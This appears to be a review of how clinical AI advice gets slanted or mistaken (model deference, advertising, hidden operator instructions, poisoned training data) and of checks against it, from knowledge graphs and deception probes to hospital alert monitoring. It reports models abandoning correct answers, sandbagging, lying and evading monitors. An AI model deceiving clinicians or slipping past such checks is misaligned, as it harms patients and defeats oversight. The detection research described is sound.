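Models can also abandon a correct answer when nobody argues with them. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on two sets of medical exam questions and one set of real clinical cases. They first offered each model the correct answer and one wrong one. If it chose correctly, they introduced another wrong answer and asked it to stick or switch. They repeated this until it switched or no wrong answers remained.

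Even a small chance of switching at each step adds up over a conversation. A model that doesn't switch 90% of the time at each of three steps will complete all three without switching only 73% of the time. On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, the models averaged 57.4% when they saw all the options at once and 41.0% when they saw them one at a time.

Most of that drop comes from three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, whose scores fell from between 58% and 70% to about 6%. Their final scores were within 0.1 points of one another, which is unlikely to reflect medical judgement and may instead be due to the wording or format of the follow-up question. Without these three models, the average fall is about 7.5 points instead of 16.4. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, lost less than one point on these questions and no more than 2.5 on either of the other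 sets.

The models did worse at maintaining a refusal. The researchers removed the correct answer, so that "none of the above" was right, and again offered wrong answers one at a time. GPT-5.2 refused all of them on 69.5% of the exam questions but only 49.0% of the clinical cases. GPT-4o did so on 41.0% and 19.2%, respectively.

Guo and colleagues attribute much of this to conversation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In their table, they compare these rates with baselines identical to the models' accuracy when the right answer was available. Elsewhere they report that some large models, including one listed at over 60%, seldom refused even when they saw all the wrong options together. The final refusal rates are worrying by themselves, because a doctor may suggest several diagnoses in a row for a patient who has none of them.

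In a separate test, after a model had rejected one wrong answer, the researchers offered it either the right answer or another wrong one. On the clinical cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of the right answers and 20.1% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 94.4% and 53.0%, respectively. Qwen 3 32B accepted 47.2% of each, so its acceptance didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

Doctors may not think of the patient's record as an influence either. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that models can repeat a false recommendation in a discharge note as if it were standard care. The doctor using the tool did not suggest the false recommendation and may not have read the old note.

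### How much a short instruction repairs

Another group led from Mount Sinai tested whether a few sentences of reminders could correct a model's advice when a request conflicted with a patient's safety. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that the group gave 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 601 cases with safe and potentially harmful options. The group based 100 of the cases on material from a hospital database and the rest on 50 invented templates, which it varied. The reminders encouraged the models to verify requests that conflicted with safety or refer them to someone else.

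The reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. That is a good improvement for a few sentences, but about three-fifths of the harmful choices remained. The average is precise because it is based on more than 10 million outputs, but producing more outputs does not make the cases more varied.

The researchers also repeated identical requests ten times. In 80.4% of these sets of ten, all the answers fell into the same category, but some of the other sets included both safe and potentially harmful choices. A hospital that tried each dangerous request once and got a safe answer could not be sure of getting a safe answer the next time.

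Lopez and colleagues instead told three models that the clinician was inexperienced, added a sentence in which the clinician admitted doubt, or did both. For GPT-5 without extra reasoning, misleading notes had cut the share of answers containing the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Each change reversed that drop without removing the benefit of an expert's notes. Across the three models, the share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in most of its answers fell from 24.2% to 1.2%.

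The added instructions improved the most dangerous advice least. GPT-5 repeated 11 of the 27 potentially fatal steps at least once without the instructions and between 10 and 14 with them. The increase to 14 may be chance because there were so few steps, but the results show no reliable benefit.

Reminders are also a poor defence against the organization that runs the tool, because it writes the instructions and can leave the reminder out. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, the hostile model differed from the aligned one only in its hidden instructions. A safety reminder would also have no obvious effect on advertising if the advertised drug is medically acceptable, because recommending it does not conflict with safety.

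### Deception, error and deference

All of these influences can mislead a doctor, but whether they count as deception depends on whose goal the misleading advice serves.

| What moves the advice | Whose goal it serves | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement that the operator puts in the model's input without telling the doctor | The sponsor's and the operator's | Deception |
| A hidden instruction to promote one choice | The operator's | Deception |
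| A preference for familiar brands, learned from ordinary text | Nobody's, as far as anyone has shown | Error |
| A false recommendation in an old discharge note | Nobody's, if its writer was mistaken | Misinformation |
| The doctor's own honest but wrong opinion | Nobody's | Deference |
| An unsafe request that the user makes by mistake | Nobody's | Deference |

The undisclosed advertisement is deceptive even when the drug is a reasonable choice. The doctor believes that the model recommends the drug for clinical reasons, but payment is part of the reason, much as it was for Practice Fusion's pain alert. Clearly notifying the doctor would remove most of the deception, though the slant might remain. The label in Omar's test was visible to the model, but a doctor who saw only the answer would usually not have known about it.

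Deference is harder to classify. Training on users' ratings can reward agreement, and the working definition treats what training rewards as a model's goal. One could therefore say that a model deceives when it repeats a user's diagnosis, especially if it presents the diagnosis as independent analysis. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* gives this view some support. The researchers tested five models with questions about drug safety and concluded that general-purpose models tend to put helpfulness ahead of critical thinking.

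But the experiments with clinicians' notes show only that the doctor's opinion changed the model's answer. This would also happen if the model honestly treated the opinion as evidence, which it often is. To establish deception, researchers would have to show that the model agrees with the doctor more when agreement earns a higher reward and the medical evidence stays the same. Until then, "deference" is the safer term. In either case, a hospital can reduce the effect by leaving the doctor's opinion out of the model's first prompt.

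### Products that carry advertising

Some of the tools that doctors use already carry advertisements. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* quotes an article naming OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' medical questions, as a tool that uses advertising revenue to offer free access. EBSCO sells a competing product, so it has an interest in the comparison. EBSCO also notes that certain AI tools for clinicians now sell advertisements for placement beside editorial content about the same product, which the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises journals not to do.

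General chatbots are starting to carry advertising too. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it planned to put advertising in ChatGPT, and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026) reports that companies such as OpenAI have since begun to include it, while doctors increasingly use chatbots for medical information. In *Advertising and large language models* (2026), Crossman, Weng and colleagues write that language models already help to summarize evidence and sort patients by urgency in ophthalmology, and warn that advertising in these models could affect patients' choices.

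Omar's results do not show that any of these products gives slanted advice. An advertisement beside an answer may influence the doctor, but it can influence the model only if the software includes it in the model's input. Omar's experiment included the advertisement in the input, used one advertisement and one question per conversation, and did not test specialized clinical tools. A tool that retrieves guidelines might be less susceptible because the model would have other text to rely on, but the tool might also retrieve promotional text.

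Prepared cases have other limits. Exam questions and published cases are tidier than a patient's record, and real doctors write longer and messier notes than the simulated clinicians did. Some models may have been trained on the New England Journal cases, which would probably help them keep the right diagnosis, making misleading notes look less harmful than they are. A vendor can also change the model or its instructions after a test. None of these four tests measured what doctors prescribed or what happened to patients.

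A hospital could repeat the advertising test on its own product. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 47.6%, the average effect, it would need about 240 cases with the advertisement and another 240 without. Only the vendor may be able to supply a version without advertising, so the hospital should ask for one before signing the contract.

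## Tests of automated checks on a system's advice

A test on prepared cases shows how a product behaved on the day of the test, while an automated check can run on every piece of advice before the doctor sees it. The check compares the advice with references such as a database of medical facts, the source that the advice cites, or the model's other answers to the same question. Developers built most of these checks to find honest mistakes, and a check that catches many of them may still miss advice that someone has designed to get past it.

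### Comparing advice with stored medical knowledge

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) used one to screen models they had deliberately corrupted by adding false medical text to the training data. According to NYU Langone, where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of harmful output. The corrupted models still did well on standard medical tests, so a hospital choosing a product by these scores would have had no warning. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that such scores can't be the main evidence that a model is safe.

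Alber's screening software reduces each medical statement in a model's output to two terms and a relation, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". It flags the text if it can't find the same relation in the graph. The software caught 91.9% of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) also reports an F1 score of 85.7% for the software. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were right, so this score implies that about 80% of the alarms were right.

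The 80% figure depends on how much of the tested text was harmful, so a hospital could not expect the same share of its alarms to be correct. If half the tested text was harmful, the software wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless text. If a quarter was harmful, it wrongly flagged about 7.5%. At the 7.5% rate, a hospital with 10 deceptive recommendations among 10,000 would get 9 true alarms and about 750 false ones.

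Flagging whatever the knowledge graph lacks also penalizes new drugs and recent findings. FAITH, the program Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) present in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, instead skips any claim whose terms it can't find in the graph. For the rest, it finds the shortest path between the two terms and scores how well the links along that path fit the claim. If the graph links a drug to a disease as a contraindication, for example, a claim that the drug treats the disease should score badly.

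Twenty UK clinicians rated answers to medical questions and marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. FAITH found 59% of the marked claims, and the clinicians had marked 65% of the claims it picked. In 83.6% of the flawed answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring ones, but that narrows the search very little if an answer contains only seven or eight claims. FAITH's results got worse when the researchers deleted a fifth of the terms in the graph it relies on or added many random links, so its reliability depends on whoever maintains the graph.

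Checking advice against a knowledge graph works well against invented facts, even those a corrupted model repeats the same way every time, but poorly against true statements that mislead. Dapagliflozin does treat heart failure, so a recommendation of it prompted by an advertisement would pass. So would a reordered list of drugs, or an alert that leaves out the cheapest treatment. The graph also contains nothing to show whether a clinic's alert should fire at 130 or 140.

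### Comparing a claim with its source

Other software checks whether a cited source supports the claim attached to it. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe SourceCheckup, a program they built to split a model's answer into statements, fetch the cited pages and have a language model judge whether the pages support each statement. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

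Nobody had told these models to mislead. If three in ten statements from a model like this lack support, a missing source is a reason to doubt a statement but very weak evidence of deception.

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, checked claims against clinical guidelines and corrected the ones that failed. Their method has five steps:

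1. GPT-4o answers a question using guideline passages.
2. It splits the answer into single claims, typically about seven.
3. For each claim, the software retrieves the seven most similar passages, and GPT-4o labels the claim true or false.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the false claims, and the software checks them again, up to three times.
5. GPT-4o rewrites the whole answer with the corrected claims.

Medical experts then judged whether each label was right:

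| Questions | Wrong claims caught | Correct claims passed | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the method | 78% | 96% | 66% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Real cases from a hospital's tumour board | 46% | 99% | 85% |
| Neurology | 52% | 100% | 86% |

The method caught the most errors on the questions the researchers had used to tune it, and missed about half of the errors on the other three sets. Its false-alarm rate was very low. Its corrections improved 20 of the 40 tumour-board answers and made three worse. The paper's summary also mentions an 80% detection rate for hallucinations, but that figure comes from another model, MedGemma, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o caught 25% of the hallucinations in the tumour-board answers. Neither percentage is very reliable, because there were only about five hallucinations to detect.

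When the researchers tuned the check by adding four worked examples to GPT-4o's instructions, it caught 78% of wrong claims, up from 44%, but only 61% of its alarms were right, down from 95%. They accepted the extra false alarms because the rewriting step could dismiss them. A doctor who has to read every alarm might prefer the instructions without the examples.

GPT-4o both generated the answers and checked them. This is tolerable when the aim is to find accidental errors, but a vendor that instructed a model to favour a drug could give the checker the same instruction. A hospital worried about deception should run the check with a different model and its own copy of the guidelines.

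A source can also support a false claim. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example of a badly chosen passage that appears to support giving aspirin to children with viral infections, which can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. The program therefore checks claims against both the passage and a knowledge graph. This problem matters even more for deception, because a sponsor can publish a document containing exactly what its software will later cite.

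### Comparing a report with the patient's record

Some checks need no medical judgement. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a patient's risk of developing diabetes within a year and writes a report for the doctor. Fixed rules compare the report with the calculated risk, the values in the patient's record, the trends in those values and the list of retrieved guideline passages. In one demonstration, the researchers altered a report to claim that a patient's fasting glucose was rising when the record showed it was stable. The software displayed the altered claim and the recorded trend side by side.

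The rules caught all 12 errors that the researchers planted and raised no false alarms on 12 clean cases. A separate check used a language model to assess whether guideline passages supported the recommendations. It caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged none of 20 supported ones. In three of the four misses, the model's output was "uncertain", which the software counted as a pass. If the software had counted "uncertain" as an alarm, the check would have caught 19 of the 20, though it might also have flagged some supported claims.

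These numbers are small, so even with no false alarms in 20 cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The fixed rules will probably be more reliable in practice, since checking whether 164 differs from 146 takes no interpretation. But they would not catch a false reading in the record itself, or a slanted threshold in the rule that decides when blood pressure counts as a risk factor.

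Adding a checker to a system doesn't guarantee reliable advice. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) tested seven designs on 72 real cases. The best design scored 0.594 out of 1. It used several models, including a fact-checker that could search the medical literature and did not see the earlier reasoning. An oncologist who reviewed answers from a top-performing system still found citation errors, outdated claims and overconfidence.

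### Comparing a model's answers with one another

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The software puts the same question to the model several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely they are spread. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, then

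semantic entropy = − sum of *p* × log₂ *p*.

Suppose a doctor's software generates ten answers to the question of which drug a patient should take. If all ten are metformin, the entropy is 0. If five are metformin, three are a second drug and two are a third, the entropy is about 1.5 bits. Answers are grouped by meaning because comparing only the words would count "twice a day" and "every 12 hours" as a disagreement, even though they are the same advice.

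Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time.

The method can detect guesses because a model's answers vary when nothing in it strongly favours one. An instruction to promote a drug does favour one answer, so the model would name that drug ten times out of ten, giving an entropy of 0, the same score as a well-established fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the test for arbitrary errors and set aside models that are consistently wrong because of their training data or that lie to obtain a reward.

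Using entropy to check advice can make some slanted advice look more trustworthy than honest advice. An unbiased model that divides its answers among three acceptable drugs looks unreliable, while one that always chooses the sponsor's drug looks reliable. In Omar's experiment, an advertisement moved some models from never choosing a drug to always choosing it, so a doctor who relied on entropy would have trusted their recommendation of the advertised drug.

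Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested a medical version of this check on 546 emergency admissions. A language-model agent called MIRA-v2 worked through each case five times, ordering tests and then choosing a diagnosis, and the researchers scored how well its diagnoses agreed. Among the 269 cases with the highest agreement, between three and nine diagnoses were wrong, depending on the underlying model. Agreement therefore separates safe cases from doubtful ones well when errors are unintentional. In the few errors that remained, the system gave the same wrong answer every time, which is what a deceptive system would do deliberately.

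### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe examines the numbers a model computes while writing, called activations, whereas the checks described so far examine only the text. To build a probe, researchers record activations while a model gives honest and deceptive answers, then find weights that separate the two. For a new answer, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and flags the answer if the total exceeds a threshold.

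In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained on simple examples, such as a model told to lie about known facts, could detect deception in more realistic ones. In these, Llama 3.3 70B hid an insider trade or deliberately did badly on a test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged it insufficient as a robust defence.

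*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 72,000 honest and dishonest responses from four models in seven settings. Existing detectors, including probes, consistently missed some types of lie, especially where a reader could not tell from the conversation alone that the model was lying. Misleading medical advice is often of this type, since the doctor usually can't see the instruction or payment behind it.

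The 1% false-alarm rate may not hold in a clinic either. It came from ordinary conversations, and a probe trained on talk of lies and secrets might react to a mention of a patient who hides a drinking problem from the family. A hospital would have to measure both rates again on medical advice, which would require known examples of deception. Researchers usually produce these by telling a model to lie, but such lies may not resemble deception that a model has learned in training.

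Many probes detect a mismatch between what a model represents as true and what it writes. They may miss a falsehood learned from corrupted training data, because the model may represent it as true. Alber's knowledge graph could catch such an error. These probes can also miss deception by true statements, which involves no such mismatch.

A probe also needs access to the model's activations. A hospital can read them if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but a vendor that runs the model elsewhere normally returns only text. The vendor could run the probe itself, which might protect the hospital from an intruder but offers little protection from the vendor.

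### Systems that leave a record to audit

Developers can design a system whose decisions a reviewer can retrace, instead of adding a detector afterwards. Rule-based systems are the simplest way to do this. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for choosing an antibiotic before laboratory results arrive. The same facts always produce the same output, and a reviewer can trace that output to particular rules. One set of rules proposes a class of antibiotic. Another can block the proposal, for instance if information is missing or a drug with a narrower effect would do. The system then gives no recommendation and records the reason.

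This design is harder to slant because it names only one class of antibiotic, so a sponsor can't move its brand up a list. The developers also specify a fixed set of invented patients, with the correct output for each, and run the software on all of them. In the blood-pressure example, a test patient at 135 who should get no alert would expose a change in the threshold from 140 to 130, but a patient at 150 would not, because that patient gets an alert under either threshold.

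This test, like a comparison with the approved version, can't find a slant that was there from the start. Gárate and colleagues present a design and a way to test it but no results from patients, so it is unclear how often such a system would decline to give advice that a doctor needed.

Bao's own system, Decision2Care, brings some of this traceability to a model that learned from data. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as the possible diagnoses or the next test, rather than writing an explanation. A program with fixed rules then acts on those probabilities. The system records the options, their probabilities and the information available at that point. It diagnosed 86.5% of the 546 admissions correctly and took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, compared with more than 90 seconds for MIRA-v2.

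That speed makes it practical to remove a piece of evidence and run the case again. For patients with pancreatitis, removing the lipase and amylase blood-test results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing the imaging reports changed nothing. Guidelines use these blood tests to diagnose pancreatitis, so the result is reassuring. An auditor who suspected that an advertisement or an old discharge note had influenced the advice could remove that text in the same way. If the recommended drug changed, the auditor would know that the text had influenced it, without relying on the model's explanation.

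Decision2Care sends uncertain diagnoses to a doctor. With a confidence threshold of 0.70, it flagged 277 of the 546 cases, including 67 of its 71 wrong diagnoses. The other 210 were false alarms, which amount to 44% of its correct diagnoses. That rate may be acceptable where a doctor would otherwise review every case, but it is far too high for detecting rare deception.

The researchers also replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, which is close to what someone falsifying a record might do. Accuracy fell to 22.2%, but the system's confidence also fell, and it flagged about 96% of the cases for review. Only three or four wrong diagnoses per run escaped review. But a careful deceiver would insert a result that pointed clearly to another disease instead of one that fitted no disease.

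In each of the system's four confident errors, its confidence jumped from below 0.5 to above 0.7 after a single imaging report. One report described findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system adopted that diagnosis although the patient's recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis. When the researchers removed the reports, the system reached the right diagnosis in three of the four cases. Nobody had falsified these reports, but a false one could presumably have the same effect, and re-running the case without it would show how much the diagnosis depended on it.

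The record has gaps that a vendor could exploit. The model assigns probabilities only to the options on the list, so a cheap drug that the vendor left off would never appear in the record. If training had biased the model toward a sponsor's drug, the record would show a high probability for that drug but not the reason for it. Comparing the choices of different models can help detect such a bias. Bao and colleagues ran the same system with two other models and got similar accuracy, so a hospital could do the same and compare the results. This is a form of peer comparison in which only the model differs.

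### What each check requires

| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | The advice and a trusted graph | False medical facts, even when the model repeats them consistently | Misleading true statements, omissions |
| Citation check | The advice and its sources or a guideline | Claims that the source doesn't support | Claims from a slanted source |
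| Comparison with the record | The advice and the patient's data | Altered values and trends | False entries in the record, slanted thresholds |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers to the same question | Unstable guesses | Any falsehood told consistently |
| Probe | The model's activations | Some lies similar to its training examples | Falsehoods the model learned as true, unfamiliar types of lie |
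| Decision record with re-runs | The record and a way to repeat the case | Advice that depends on one suspicious item | Missing options, preferences learned in training |
| Fixed rules with test patients | The software and the expected outputs | Changes made after approval | A slant that was there from the start |

A hospital can do the first three using only advice and documents it has or can obtain. The others require some cooperation from the vendor, unless the hospital runs the system itself.

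### How many alarms a clinic would face

Vladika's results on real tumour-board cases give fairly realistic rates. The method caught 46% of wrong claims and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones. Suppose a clinic's software gives 1,000 answers a month with seven claims each, and that of these 7,000 claims, 350 (5%) are honest mistakes and seven (0.1%) are deceptive. The 5% is close to the rate of inaccuracies in the tumour-board answers. The 0.1% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often claims are deceptive.

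| Type of claim | Claims in a month | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 7 | 3 |
| Honest mistake | 350 | 161 |
| Correct | 6,643 | 66 |
| Total | 7,000 | 230 |

The clinic would face about 11 alarms every working day, or 230 a month. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 19 hours. Most of that time would be well spent, because about 70% of the alarms would concern claims that were wrong. But only three of the 230 would involve deception, and each would look much like the 161 honest mistakes. Even three is optimistic, because it assumes that the method catches deceptive claims as often as honest mistakes.

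Sorting the alarms by the product each flagged claim favours would help. Suppose all seven deceptive claims promote one drug, which appears in only 20 of the month's claims. The clinic would expect three or four alarms about that drug. If all 20 claims came from an honest system, the chance of three or more alarms would be about 3%. That is low enough to justify reading the 20 claims closely, but a clinic that did this for 100 drugs would find two or three such clusters by chance. A second cluster for the same drug the next month would be much harder to attribute to chance.

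## Hospital monitoring data on faulty decision support after it goes live

Hospital software usually logs every alert it shows, with the date and the doctor's response. Hospitals can search these logs for faults that nobody noticed during patient care. The founding study began by accident in February 2013, when an alert failed to appear while a researcher was demonstrating the patient-record system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alert should have suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid, for at least a year. It did not appear for several test patients who clearly met these conditions.

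### Four faults at one hospital

The alert had been failing for more than three years. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced this fault and three others:

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | Over three years | 9,774 missed alerts | By chance, in a demonstration |
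| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions that no patient could meet | 850 days | 176,708 missed alerts | Graphs of how often alerts fired |
| All reminders | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users' reports |
| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart disease | An outside service stopped recognizing these drugs, so patients already taking them got the alert | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users' reports |

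The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same alert can fire several times for one patient.

Users quickly reported the extra alerts, which were hard to miss. After the upgrade, alerts in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy suggested mammograms and Pap smears. The faults that stopped alerts from appearing lasted far longer. Wright and colleagues found the lead-test fault only when they graphed all 201 active alerts, and by then someone had repaired the rule without documenting the change.

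Finding the cause was also difficult. Staff were supposed to record every edit in a change log, but it listed no edits to the lead-test rule since 2006. An automatic log had recorded some changes, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct them. The researchers had to restore backup tapes, which showed that two conditions, on sex and smoking status, had been added with no values filled in. They suspected that an employee had opened the rule by mistake but could not confirm it. An investigator looking into a deliberate edit would have had the same incomplete records.

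The researchers also surveyed hospital informatics leaders through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one such fault, and 19 experienced them at least once a year. Users' reports had revealed faults at 24 of the 29 sites, while reviews of performance reports had revealed them at only six. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every fault before it reached users. Leaders who had seen faults may have been more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common faults are nationally.

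### Faults at other hospitals

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, classified 68 faults from 14 US sites. Users had reported 37 of them, and reviews of firing data had revealed 17. In one case, a connection to an outside service failed, and an alert about medical imaging went from more than 1,000 firings a day to none. Automated monitoring detected the drop, although nobody complained during the four days the alert was off.

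Thirty-seven of the 68 alerts had been faulty from the day they went live, so their logs contained no fault-free period for comparison. In 14 cases, the alert fired for the right patients but showed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action. Counting alerts would not reveal that kind of fault, or show that a sponsor's pill had been moved from third to first on a list of drugs.

The most common causes of faults were mistakes in designing or building a rule, new codes that nobody had added to the rule, and defects in the health record software. All the categories describe mistakes or technical failures, but this is weak evidence that rules are rarely slanted on purpose, because a reviewer who finds a wrong number in a rule would normally record it as a building mistake, even if someone had entered it deliberately.

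Later studies found similar problems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine faults involving how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or as eye drops. In 2025, *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* reported eight faults in a single blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. The team traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and a review of patients' charts, although it also monitored how often the alert fired.

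### How firing-rate monitoring works

A monitor counts how often an alert fires, estimates how often it should fire, and flags a large or lasting difference. Researchers at Brigham estimated the expected count from periods when each alert worked normally, allowing for growth over time and lower counts on weekends. For the amiodarone alert, they expected 33,293 firings during the fault and counted 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774.

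Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, used control charts, a method of separating normal variation from a real change. Their charts flagged an alert if its count met any of these conditions:

1. One count is more than three standard deviations from the average.
2. Two out of three consecutive counts are more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side.
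3. Eight or more consecutive counts are on the same side of the average.
4. Six or more consecutive counts steadily rise or fall.

Suppose a clinic's blood-pressure alert normally fires 100 times a week. For a count like this, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so it is 10 here. The first test then flags any week below 70 or above 130. The table compares an alert that suddenly stops with one that loses about two firings a week:

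| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow drift | 104 | 87 | 104 | 88 | 97 | 80 | 95 | 91 | 77 | 86 | 83 |

The first test detects the sudden stop in week 1. The drifting alert never falls below 70 firings a week, and the third test detects the drift only in week 11, the eighth week in a row below 100. By then the alert has missed 108 firings.

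The amiodarone fault was a slow drift of this kind. The alert still worked for patients already taking the drug, because they kept the old code. It failed for new patients, who had the new code, but it would not have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year. The alert count therefore stayed normal for the first year, then gradually fell as new patients replaced old ones. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six models on known faults. Five detected the lead-test fault and the sixth detected the amiodarone fault, so a hospital may need more than one model.

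The same tests would catch some deliberate changes. If someone lowered the blood-pressure threshold from 140 to 130 and the alert fired for 500 patients instead of 300, the weekly count would rise from 100 to about 167, and the first test would flag the increase at once. Lowering the threshold to 139 might add only seven alerts a week, which could go unnoticed for months.

A monitor has to compare each week's seasonal alerts with the same week in earlier years, because a reminder about flu vaccination, for example, should fire often in autumn and hardly at all in summer. Kassakian's hospital, in Oregon, switched its flu alerts off after each season and twice forgot to switch one back on. A chart of recent weeks would have missed the error because the count would have stayed at zero.

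### How many flags turn out to be faults

Kassakian and colleagues examined five years of data on 226 alerts. An expert looking at graphs picked out 21 unusual patterns. Four were confirmed faults that neither users nor analysts had noticed, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained.

The control charts could be used on 154 of the alerts. They flagged 62, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had picked out. The researchers therefore reported that the charts caught 95% of anomalies and that 29% of their flags were correct, counting a flag as correct if the expert had also found the pattern unusual. At most four of the 62 flagged alerts (about 6%) were confirmed to be faulty, though some of the unexplained ones may also have been.

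If weekly counts follow a bell curve and each week is independent, a hospital with 200 alerts that all work properly would still get about 28 false flags a year by chance from the first test and about 40 from the third. An investigator looking for deception would also have to set aside the correct flags that came from accidental faults.

A change in medical practice can look like a fault too. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 Mayo Clinic alerts that interrupt the user's work. In April 2023, doctors and nurses suddenly began dismissing many more warnings that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. Technical staff found no error in the alert's rule and no recent change to it. The increase came around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone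 to wear masks.

### What overrides and comments add

A user overrides an alert by dismissing it without following it. A high override rate can be a sign of bad advice, but high rates are normal. They can exceed 90% for medication alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). At the Mayo Clinic, 11 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Users dismissed these about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. An expert panel reviewed eight of the 11 and attributed four to regulatory requirements, three to poor design and one to overlapping tasks.

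Overriding an alert can also be the right clinical decision, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode a blood-pressure alert for kidney patients 742 times out of 1,243. Their most common reason, given 283 times, was that they would repeat the measurement, which is a sensible response to one high reading.

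A more basic problem with using override rates to detect deception is that doctors may rarely override a slanted alert that persuades them. A hospital that reviews its most frequently overridden alerts first could therefore reach the slanted one last.

Written comments are more informative because they can identify the fault. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied what users typed when they overrode alerts at the hospital group that includes Brigham. Of 282 rules that had fired, 120 had at least ten comments. They read samples of these comments and checked them against patients' records. They classified 62 rules as broken and 13 as needing improvement, together 27% of the 282. A rule counted as broken if it had misfired even once, so this does not mean that 27% of alerts were wrong. The other 162 rules had too few comments to check, and some may also have been faulty.

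One rule was meant to warn about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that the blood sample was damaged. Doctors complained about alerts for patients whose potassium was normal. After staff corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. If a monitoring system's only data had come from before the correction, it would have classed 977 alerts a week as normal.

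The researchers also tested ways to decide which rules to review first. Of the 20 rules with the highest share of alerts that drew a comment, only eight were faulty, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected from picking 20 at random. Using a word list to rank rules by how often their comments contained signs of frustration put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A trained text classifier put 17 there but took much more work. The hospital group now emails all comments to the responsible staff every day, with the frustrated ones highlighted.

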